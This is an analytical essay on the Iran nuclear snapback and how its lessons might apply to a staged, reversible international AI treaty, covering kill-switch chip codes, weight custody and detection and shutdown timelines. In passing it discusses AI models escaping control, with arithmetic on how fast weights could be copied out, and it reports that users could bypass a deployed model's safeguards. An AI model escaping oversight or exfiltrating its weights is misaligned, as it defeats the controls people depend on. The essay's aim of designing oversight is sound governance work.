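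Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from the sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed since 2006. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July 2015 in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which contains the snapback.

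### A veto that restores sanctions

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the steps:

1. A participant takes its complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council that it believes Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
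3. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution after 30 days, the old sanctions return without another vote.

A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China). A permanent member can normally veto sanctions. Under the snapback, the members vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back, and the other permanent members cannot use their vetoes to stop this. Britain could therefore restore the sanctions even if the other 14 members disagreed. Germany had no veto, so it could start the process but would have needed a permanent member to veto the resolution, or seven members to withhold their votes.

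The participants' right to use the snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council was due to end its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue.

### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. On 20 August 2020 his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, nevertheless notified the Council that Iran was in breach. According to DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020), Britain, France and Germany immediately rejected the move.

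The dispute was about who counted as a participant. Craft (2020), the US ambassador to the UN, set out the American case in *Letter dated 21 August 2020*. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the participants, including the United States, and does not require them to remain in the deal. Paragraph 11 gives the right to any participant "State", which excludes the European Union. Craft inferred that the drafters had considered how to limit the right and had chosen only that limit. She also argued that the deal consisted of non-binding political commitments, so the United States could abandon them and keep its rights under the resolution.

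Thirteen members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to the Council's president to disagree, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, which held the presidency, declined to act because the members had not reached consensus. Niger took over the presidency in September and upheld that decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020). The United States declared that month that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

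Craft's reading fits the wording of the resolution, but it would let a state abandon its side of a bargain and still punish the other side for doing the same. The resolution also did not name anyone who could decide whether the clock had started. The sanctions were supposed to return even if nobody called a vote, but the other members avoided this by denying that the clock had started.

### The European use in 2025

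Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) opened the dispute stage on 14 January 2020 but later suspended it. They waited until 28 August 2025 to notify the Council, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. They also wanted to finish the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

In their notification, the E3 (2025) invoked the snapback "each acting individually", so a successful challenge to one country's standing would not have disqualified the other two. They cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Iran was also running thousands of advanced centrifuges, enriching uranium at prohibited sites and restricting IAEA inspectors.

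The E3 had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections. But the agreement set no deadlines, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, and nine members voted against. Guyana and South Korea abstained, although South Korea had to submit the draft as Council president. A week later, according to Security Council Report, the members split the same way over a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months. Both drafts fell five votes short, so they would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned on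 28 September, including a ban on enriching uranium and restrictions on arms, finance and shipping.

Russia, China and Iran called the notification void. They argued that the E3 had lost their standing by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping some of their own sanctions. They also argued that the E3 had not completed the dispute stage. In their view, all UN sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025.

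The E3 had a better case than the United States had in 2020, because they had never left the deal. The objection about the dispute stage is stronger, since the E3 were relying on a process they had suspended years earlier. But paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only a notification, and most members of the Council accepted the E3's.

### Enforcement after the sanctions returned

Reversing the veto settled only whether the sanctions would return. Enforcing them still depended on the Council's ordinary procedures, which Russia and China could obstruct.

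A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions, with help from a panel of independent experts. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee did not meet between September 2025 and June 2026. It decides by consensus, and Russia and China deny that it exists. They blocked the UN's eight proposed experts for the panel, an American update to the list of sanctioned people and organisations, and the committee's reports on its own work. The committee still received 13 requests for exemptions from asset freezes, which suggests that some governments were applying the sanctions.

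The dispute spread to other subjects. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that in August 2026 the Council had still not agreed on committee chairs for the year.

The panel's mandate needed renewal in September 2026, and this time a permanent member could veto it. Eleven members voted for renewal, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution on 17 September, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The mandate ended before the Council had appointed any experts. The committee survives because it has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, and Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran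 sanctions* that the United States wants a new body to monitor them.

The war that began with Israeli and American strikes on Iran in February 2026 made the sanctions less important. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April that broadly held, but by June Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. A blockade can stop a ship whether or not its owner's government recognises the sanctions. The two governments were also bargaining over the sanctions, as part of a single settlement that would also cover the nuclear programme and the war. The fighting makes it nearly impossible to tell how much pressure the sanctions exerted on their own.

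The restored sanctions did not bring the inspectors back. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. It has since allowed visits to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the agency's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Council. Iran replied that the attacks had made safe access impossible and that it would accept inspections only as part of a wider agreement. A similar report in 2006 had led to the original sanctions, but in 2026 Russia and China opposed the decision from the start. On 7 December, ambassadors were still debating the latest UN report on Resolution 2231, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

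### What the snapback could not restore

The snapback put Iran back under resolutions from 2006 to 2010, but it did not undo what Iran had built and learned since. The table compares IAEA figures from shortly before the deal took effect with those from shortly before the June 2025 attacks.

| | Late 2015 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | About 5,600 kg, counting only uranium in gas form | About 9,900 kg in all forms |
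| Of which enriched to 60 per cent | None | About 441 kg |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed, nearly all of the oldest type | Thousands of advanced machines in operation |
| Experience with advanced centrifuges | Mostly testing | Several years of large-scale production |

The 60 per cent material matters far more than the growth in the total. By the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 60 per cent has had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 441 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. In August 2025, the E3 estimated that Iran had enough for more than nine.

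The IAEA has been unable to verify the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock since the attacks. In November 2026, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran still refused to send the uranium abroad under any deal with the United States.

Iran had given up much of its nuclear material once before, to get the deal. By January 2016 it had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and put roughly two thirds of its centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. But it kept the stored machines and the engineers who understood them. In April 2021, less than three years after the United States left the deal, it began enriching to 60 per cent.

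### A draft clause for AI

A treaty that opened AI development in steps could include a snapback. The draft below assumes nine founding members, as in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", and is meant to avoid the weaknesses of Resolution 2231.

1. Any founder that is still in the treaty, or the authority's chief inspector, may report a breach or a serious danger.
2. The developer concerned must stop training above the previous capability line, and stop releasing weights, within an hour. The chief inspector may lift this stop if the evidence does not support the report.
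3. After 30 days the previous line returns, for that developer or for everyone, unless six of the nine founders vote to keep the new one.
4. If the line returns, developers must move the weights of any model above it to the authority's data centre and delete all other copies.
5. The inspectors keep their staff, budget and powers throughout the opening, without needing a vote to renew them.
6. Members must stop supplying chips and hosted access to any country that does not apply the restored line.

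### Who may trigger it and for what

A rule that only founders still in the treaty can trigger snapback would have excluded the United States in 2020 and allowed the E3 to act in 2025. The draft does not require a founder to have kept all its own promises, because almost any government could be accused of breaking some. An official should also be required to start the countdown, so that nobody can stop the process by declining to act, as Indonesia did.

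A single founder could still make a false report to hurt a competitor. If each of the nine had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false report would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent. Requiring reports from two founders would cut the chance of a false stop to about 7 per cent, but it would also prevent a country from triggering a stop alone when it had found a real breach and could not reveal its source. One founder's report seems enough for a temporary stop, since the inspector can lift it.

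Restoring the line should be harder. Under the draft, at least four founders would have to withhold their votes. If the treaty instead required two thirds of the votes in MacAskill's design, the United States alone could end the opening.

Resolution 2231 left "significant non-performance" to the judgment of the country making the complaint. This avoided arguments over the threshold, but under a similar rule AI developers could not know in advance what would count. The treaty should list the clearest breaches, such as exceeding the compute limit, refusing an inspection, concealing a model's escape or passing weights to an unlicensed company. It should also cover dangers that are nobody's fault. If a licensed model turned out to be much more capable than predicted, the line might need to return to its earlier position even though the developer had followed every rule.

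The Iran snapback restored all the sanctions at once, and Iran had warned that it would treat this as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments. That may help explain why the E3 waited so long. The AI clause lets a founder ask for restrictions on just one developer, and the treaty should keep every developer's safety duties in force after the line returns. The right to use the clause should also last as long as the opening does, so that no founder has to use it by a set date or lose it.

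### Whether 30 days is quick enough

Thirty days is too long to wait to stop a training run. The company with 320,000 chips in the licensing example could finish three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, or seven if the 35-day dispute stage were added. METR's current trend implies that the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days. The draft therefore requires the work to stop first and allows 30 days afterwards to examine the evidence and negotiate.

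Even an hour would be long enough to copy a model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send them out in 27 minutes. If inspectors had limited the building's outgoing connections to 100 megabits per second beforehand, the same copy would take 44 hours.

Deciding to act may be the slower part, since the E3 took more than five years to trigger the snapback after opening the dispute stage. The chief inspector should therefore be required to report certain breaches, such as a model's escape, even if every government would prefer to wait.

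### Models already trained

Under Resolution 2231, returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to existing contracts, as long as the business was consistent with both the deal and the old resolutions. An AI treaty that protected existing models in a similar way would let developers keep the systems that had caused the alarm. The draft instead puts the weights in storage, as Iran did with its surplus centrifuges, but moves them out of the developer's reach.

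Surrendering a model would work best if it had always stayed on computers the inspectors could monitor. A developer could surrender its official copy in good faith without knowing that an employee or a thief had another. Inspectors could not take back published weights or the staff's knowledge, and smaller models distilled from the surrendered model might remain legal because they fell below the line. A restored line would therefore limit future training much more reliably than it would remove existing capability. Reducing that capability would take stronger measures, such as destroying computing power.

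### If a major power refuses

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions on Iran from returning, but they could refuse to apply them and block the bodies meant to enforce them. Giving AI inspectors permanent funding and powers would prevent governments from blocking enforcement in this way. A powerful government could still refuse to comply, because a treaty cannot make it admit inspectors or switch off its companies' computers.

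The refusing country might also have AI developers of its own, whereas Russia and China had no equivalent at stake in the Iranian programme. If those developers kept training above the restored line, the countries that complied would fall behind. The international developer would reduce this problem, because it could keep working above the line and give members access to its models, but members would still face strong pressure to license their own companies again.

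Cutting off chips and hosted access would hurt a country that depended on other members for both, but would do little to one that made its own chips and already held the weights. Other suppliers might also step in, as France did with India's reactor fuel. Before each opening, the authority should therefore judge whether it could force the countries it was about to admit back to the previous line. If it could not, it should treat that step as permanent and demand stronger evidence of safety.

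## Whether an AI opening could be reversed

A snapback vote can restore the old capability line, but the vote alone does not take back what people gained from the opening. To do that, an authority would need a separate method for each thing it had released.

### What an authority could take back

| Released | How to withdraw it | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Order the developer to stop training | Its models, chips and staff |
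| Hosted access | Switch the service off | Saved outputs, and models trained on them |
| Chips and data centres | Seize them, disable them or cut their power | Chips nobody declared |
| Privately held weights | Move them to the authority's data centre and delete other copies | Any secret copy |
| Published weights | Order hosting sites to remove them | Every copy people have downloaded |
| Published algorithms | Ban their use in large data centres | The knowledge itself |
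| Trained staff | Bar them from restricted work, or hire them | What they know |

Hosted access is among the easiest forms of opening to reverse, as the United States showed in June 2026 when its government ordered a halt to the deployment of Anthropic's Claude over concerns that users could bypass the model's safeguards. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project took the order as a sign that governments can change course quickly. Customers abroad may instead conclude that they cannot rely on hosted access. *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* points out that a Canadian province can offer cheap power and fast permits but cannot promise that the AI its data centres serve will keep running, because a foreign government decides that. If an authority readily switches off access,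 its customers will have a reason to want their own model weights.

Chips are physical objects that could be recovered, as the United States spent decades recovering reactor fuel, and large data centres are hard to hide. However, a chip's owner and its user can be in different countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese companies legally rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and many customers reserve capacity for five to seven years. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips. An authority that wanted to withdraw computing power from one country might therefore have to break contracts in another.

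Privately held weights can be recovered only if nobody has copied them. To make stealing a two-terabyte model take 20 years, rather than the 44 hours in the snapback example, inspectors would have to limit a site's outside connection to about 25 kilobits a second. That would carry roughly 500 words a second, which is enough for a research site but far too little for one that serves the public.

### What still slows the use of copies

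No authority can recall secret copies of weights or published algorithms, but both need computing power to be of much use. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that small chips combine poorly because they lack memory and spend too long passing data to one another. The largest successful training run on scattered computers reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. But better algorithms could make up for that thousandfold gap in about three years if they improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, or in a little over six years if they improve threefold a year.

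*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists further obstacles for people who want to improve on a published method: the computing power needed to test ideas and the small number of experts who can advance the frontier. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of this research. The shortage of experts would then matter less, because anyone with enough chips could run more copies of an AI researcher.

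Small projects are also the hardest to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on projects that run thousands of AI chips for several months. After a closure, inspectors could probably stop projects of that size, but they would be much less likely to stop someone running a downloaded model on a few machines.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, treats reversibility as one of its main principles. It describes a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival enough for the world to prepare.

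Plan A has no international developer. Companies would keep building AI under a ceiling that the two governments would raise together, so the plan gives some idea of what the end of a staged opening might look like.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the project's previous scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would trace existing chips through customer records and power use, and move them to data centres that both could monitor. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. A secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop raising the limit on AI capability, at about the level of top human experts, and use large numbers of these models to work out how to align stronger ones.

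Developers would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, along with live records of their research. Customers' conversations would stay private, and the project advises against publishing the weights of frontier models. Companies in several countries could then reach similar levels of capability, so no government or firm would have a commanding lead.

A collapse of the deal would be more dangerous after an opening, because many developers would know how to build frontier models and the world would have far more chips. The project therefore proposes that if the deal fails, the parties destroy the computing power built after it was made.

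Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the project's own estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 per cent a year if the risk were constant. Kokotajlo thinks that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse.

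### Kill switches and foreign sites

The first method of destruction is a switch inside the chip. New American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. In such a design, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority that controls the switch. The authority signs the number with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before it runs for another fixed period. The chip stops when the codes stop, so nobody has to find it or send it a message. However, a chip that has just received a 30-day code will run for another 30 days.

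Politicians may distrust a mechanism that an engineer could secretly disable. As a second method, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, Chinese forces could move to seize the American sites, and American forces could move to seize the Chinese ones. Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy their chips to stop the other side from getting them. He would use both methods, and would accept other host countries if Canada or Mongolia refused.

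Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a predecessor to this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI. Plan A would arrange the means of sabotage in advance and put the targets on foreign soil. Kokotajlo argues that this would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres outside Washington.

### The dry tinder objection

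Tom Davidson sets out the main objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A would hold back software improvements while the stock of chips kept growing, which Davidson compares to piling up dry tinder inside a city that has halted a fire at its gates.

By his reading of the project's figures, computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. At that rate, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040.

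A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that more chips would not speed up some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. The last column below shows the effect if such waiting takes up 5 per cent of the year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Year of collapse | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Time for a year of 2030 progress | The same, with 5 per cent unavoidable waiting |
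|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 365 days | 365 days |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 32 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 15 hours | 19 days |

The comment greatly weakens the 2040 figure, which is the most alarming, but even 19 days would leave governments very little time to respond. The table also leaves out a second source of rapid AI progress. Under Plan A, companies would publish algorithms that the governments then judged too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once.

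Davidson doubts that either side would detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, but he is more worried that neither would choose to destroy them. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks. The same expectation would discourage enforcement here, because a country that destroyed a cheating rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would therefore have a reason to let the cheating continue.

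China would have another reason to hold back. In the project's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. Each country also stores some chips beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to its holdings before the deal. If the two sides destroyed all other chips, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Both would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the economy.

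### How well the replies work

Kokotajlo accepts that the concern is reasonable. On detection, he answers that rival companies and governments would watch a live record of each developer's research, so they would notice dangerous work much sooner than auditors who visited once a month. A cheating developer could falsify the record, though, so inspectors would need a way to check it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that copy a data centre's network traffic. The developer commits to records that it cannot later change, and inspectors re-run a random sample of them. If 1 per cent of the records were false, inspectors would need about 300 checks, or a month at ten a day, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, as with the planted faults in the handover test.

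Kokotajlo says destroying the computers should cause enormous economic damage, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's computers over tariffs. If the damage were that large, they would destroy them only to stop something they feared even more. He admits that if American companies had a plausible safety case for superintelligence, other countries might be too frightened of the economic damage to stop them. He still thinks this would be safer than the present race, since everyone would have had several years to examine the evidence.

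That may be true, but it is a defence of the slowdown, and Davidson's objection is about what happens afterwards. The cost of destroying the chips would rise every year as the economy came to depend on them. Governments would therefore need more and more evidence of danger before acting, while the growing stock of chips gave them less time to collect it.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this variant but prefers his own. He argues that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that spare computing power would let developers use safer methods that are ten times less efficient, and that new kinds of AI may be more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones.

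His point about algorithms is correct, but it also counts against Plan A, which would publish them. An international developer could keep its methods secret, so an authority that opened development in stages would not have to choose between the two kinds of growth so early. The authority could let the stock of chips outside the developer grow only as fast as it could prove in drills that it could switch them off.

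To deal with reluctant governments, Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems might bomb the data centres without human approval. A system with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of destroying the data centres by mistake within ten years. An automatic pause in the chip codes seems much better, because governments could end it once they had established the facts.

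### MacAskill's switches and divided weights

MacAskill's note for Forethought deals with allies who fear their largest partner, whereas Plan A assumes two hostile powers. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project's data centres after the project had built AGI. Under his proposal, half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches.

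Chip codes would suit this purpose better than switches in the buildings, which American troops could guard. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use the switch alone. If any of the nine could, it would be easy to stop the United States or anyone else, but a single hostile or careless government could halt the whole project. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce that risk and still work without American consent.

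Dividing the weights would protect a model in storage. The United States would need five partners to unlock it, so any four of the other eight founders could keep it locked by refusing. If four founders lost their parts, nobody could unlock it again. But a computer usually has to decrypt a model before running it, and whoever controls the building might copy it then. Dividing the weights is therefore a good defence against theft of an unreleased model, but a weaker one if someone seizes a working data centre.

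The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix specifies where the data centres would be but doesn't mention the switches or the divided weights. Members would need to include both in the treaty from the start, because a country that already had working chips and the full weights would have little reason to accept these controls later.

### Detection, decision and shutdown

Before closure takes effect, someone has to detect the violation, governments have to decide what to do, and the machines have to stop. Closure is in time if these steps together take less time than the violator needs to build a model above the line.

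Suppose that in a slow system inspectors visit monthly and need two weeks to analyse their findings, so detection takes up to 45 days. The founders then decide within 30 days, and the chips run for up to 30 more on their last codes, for a total of up to 105 days. In a fast system, live records reveal the violation within a day, governments decide in five days, and the codes last one day, for a total of up to seven days. The table compares these totals with the time needed for several routes to a forbidden model. The building times come from Finke, and the training times assume the same 10²⁶ FLOP run as the licensing example.

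| Route | Time needed | Slow closure (105 days) | Fast closure (7 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a gigawatt data centre in 12 months, then train | 455 days | In time | In time |
| Build a large data centre in 4 months, then train | 210 days | In time | In time |
| Train on 32,000 chips already installed | 90 days | Too late | In time |
| Train on 320,000 chips already installed | 9 days | Too late | In time, by two days |
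| Start an intelligence explosion after a collapse in 2033 | 15 to 32 days | Too late | In time |
| Do the same in 2040 | 15 hours to 19 days | Too late | Too late at the shorter estimate |
| Run weights that someone already holds | None | Too late | Too late |

The slow system can respond in time to a country that has to build a data centre first, but not to one that already has the chips. An opening that lets developers install large numbers of chips therefore removes most of the time available to reverse it.

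Even with the two-day margin, inspectors would have to seize the unfinished model as well as stop the run. A developer stopped on the seventh day of a nine-day run would already have used 78 per cent of the planned computing power. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate of progress, better algorithms would make up for the rest in about 40 days.

Margins would also shrink as algorithms improved. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the 90-day run on 32,000 chips would take nine days a year later and less than one day a year after that. A seven-day closure would stop being fast enough after about 13 months, or about 28 months if efficiency tripled each year. To keep the same margin, the authority would have to shorten its response or reduce the number of chips in private hands.

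Five days for the decision may be optimistic. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing monitoring and destruction in detail but including no decision procedures. Kokotajlo reports that in about 100 war games run by his team, players representing the United States and China often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a superintelligent system had escaped. War games are weak evidence of how governments would act, but governments did take more than five years over Iran.

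Similar arithmetic applies to Finke's withdrawal clause, which would let a member leave on four months' notice if an outside country was catching up. The notice period can't start until someone has detected the outsider's new data centre and the member has decided to leave. If that takes 75 days, as in the slow system, the member is free 195 days after construction begins. An outsider that built in four months will by then have been training for 75 days, and will finish 75 days ahead if both train for the same 90 days. To start level, the member would need a notice period of no more than 45 days. If the outsider's data centre took 12 months to build, four months' notice would be short enough.

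Finke warns that building times could fall if the agreement restricted smaller projects. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the outsider might not have to build anything, because about 320 H100 chips could finish the run in 90 days and would fit in an existing server room. The outsider could then start training as soon as it had the chips, and a member that took 75 days to react would be behind before it gave notice.
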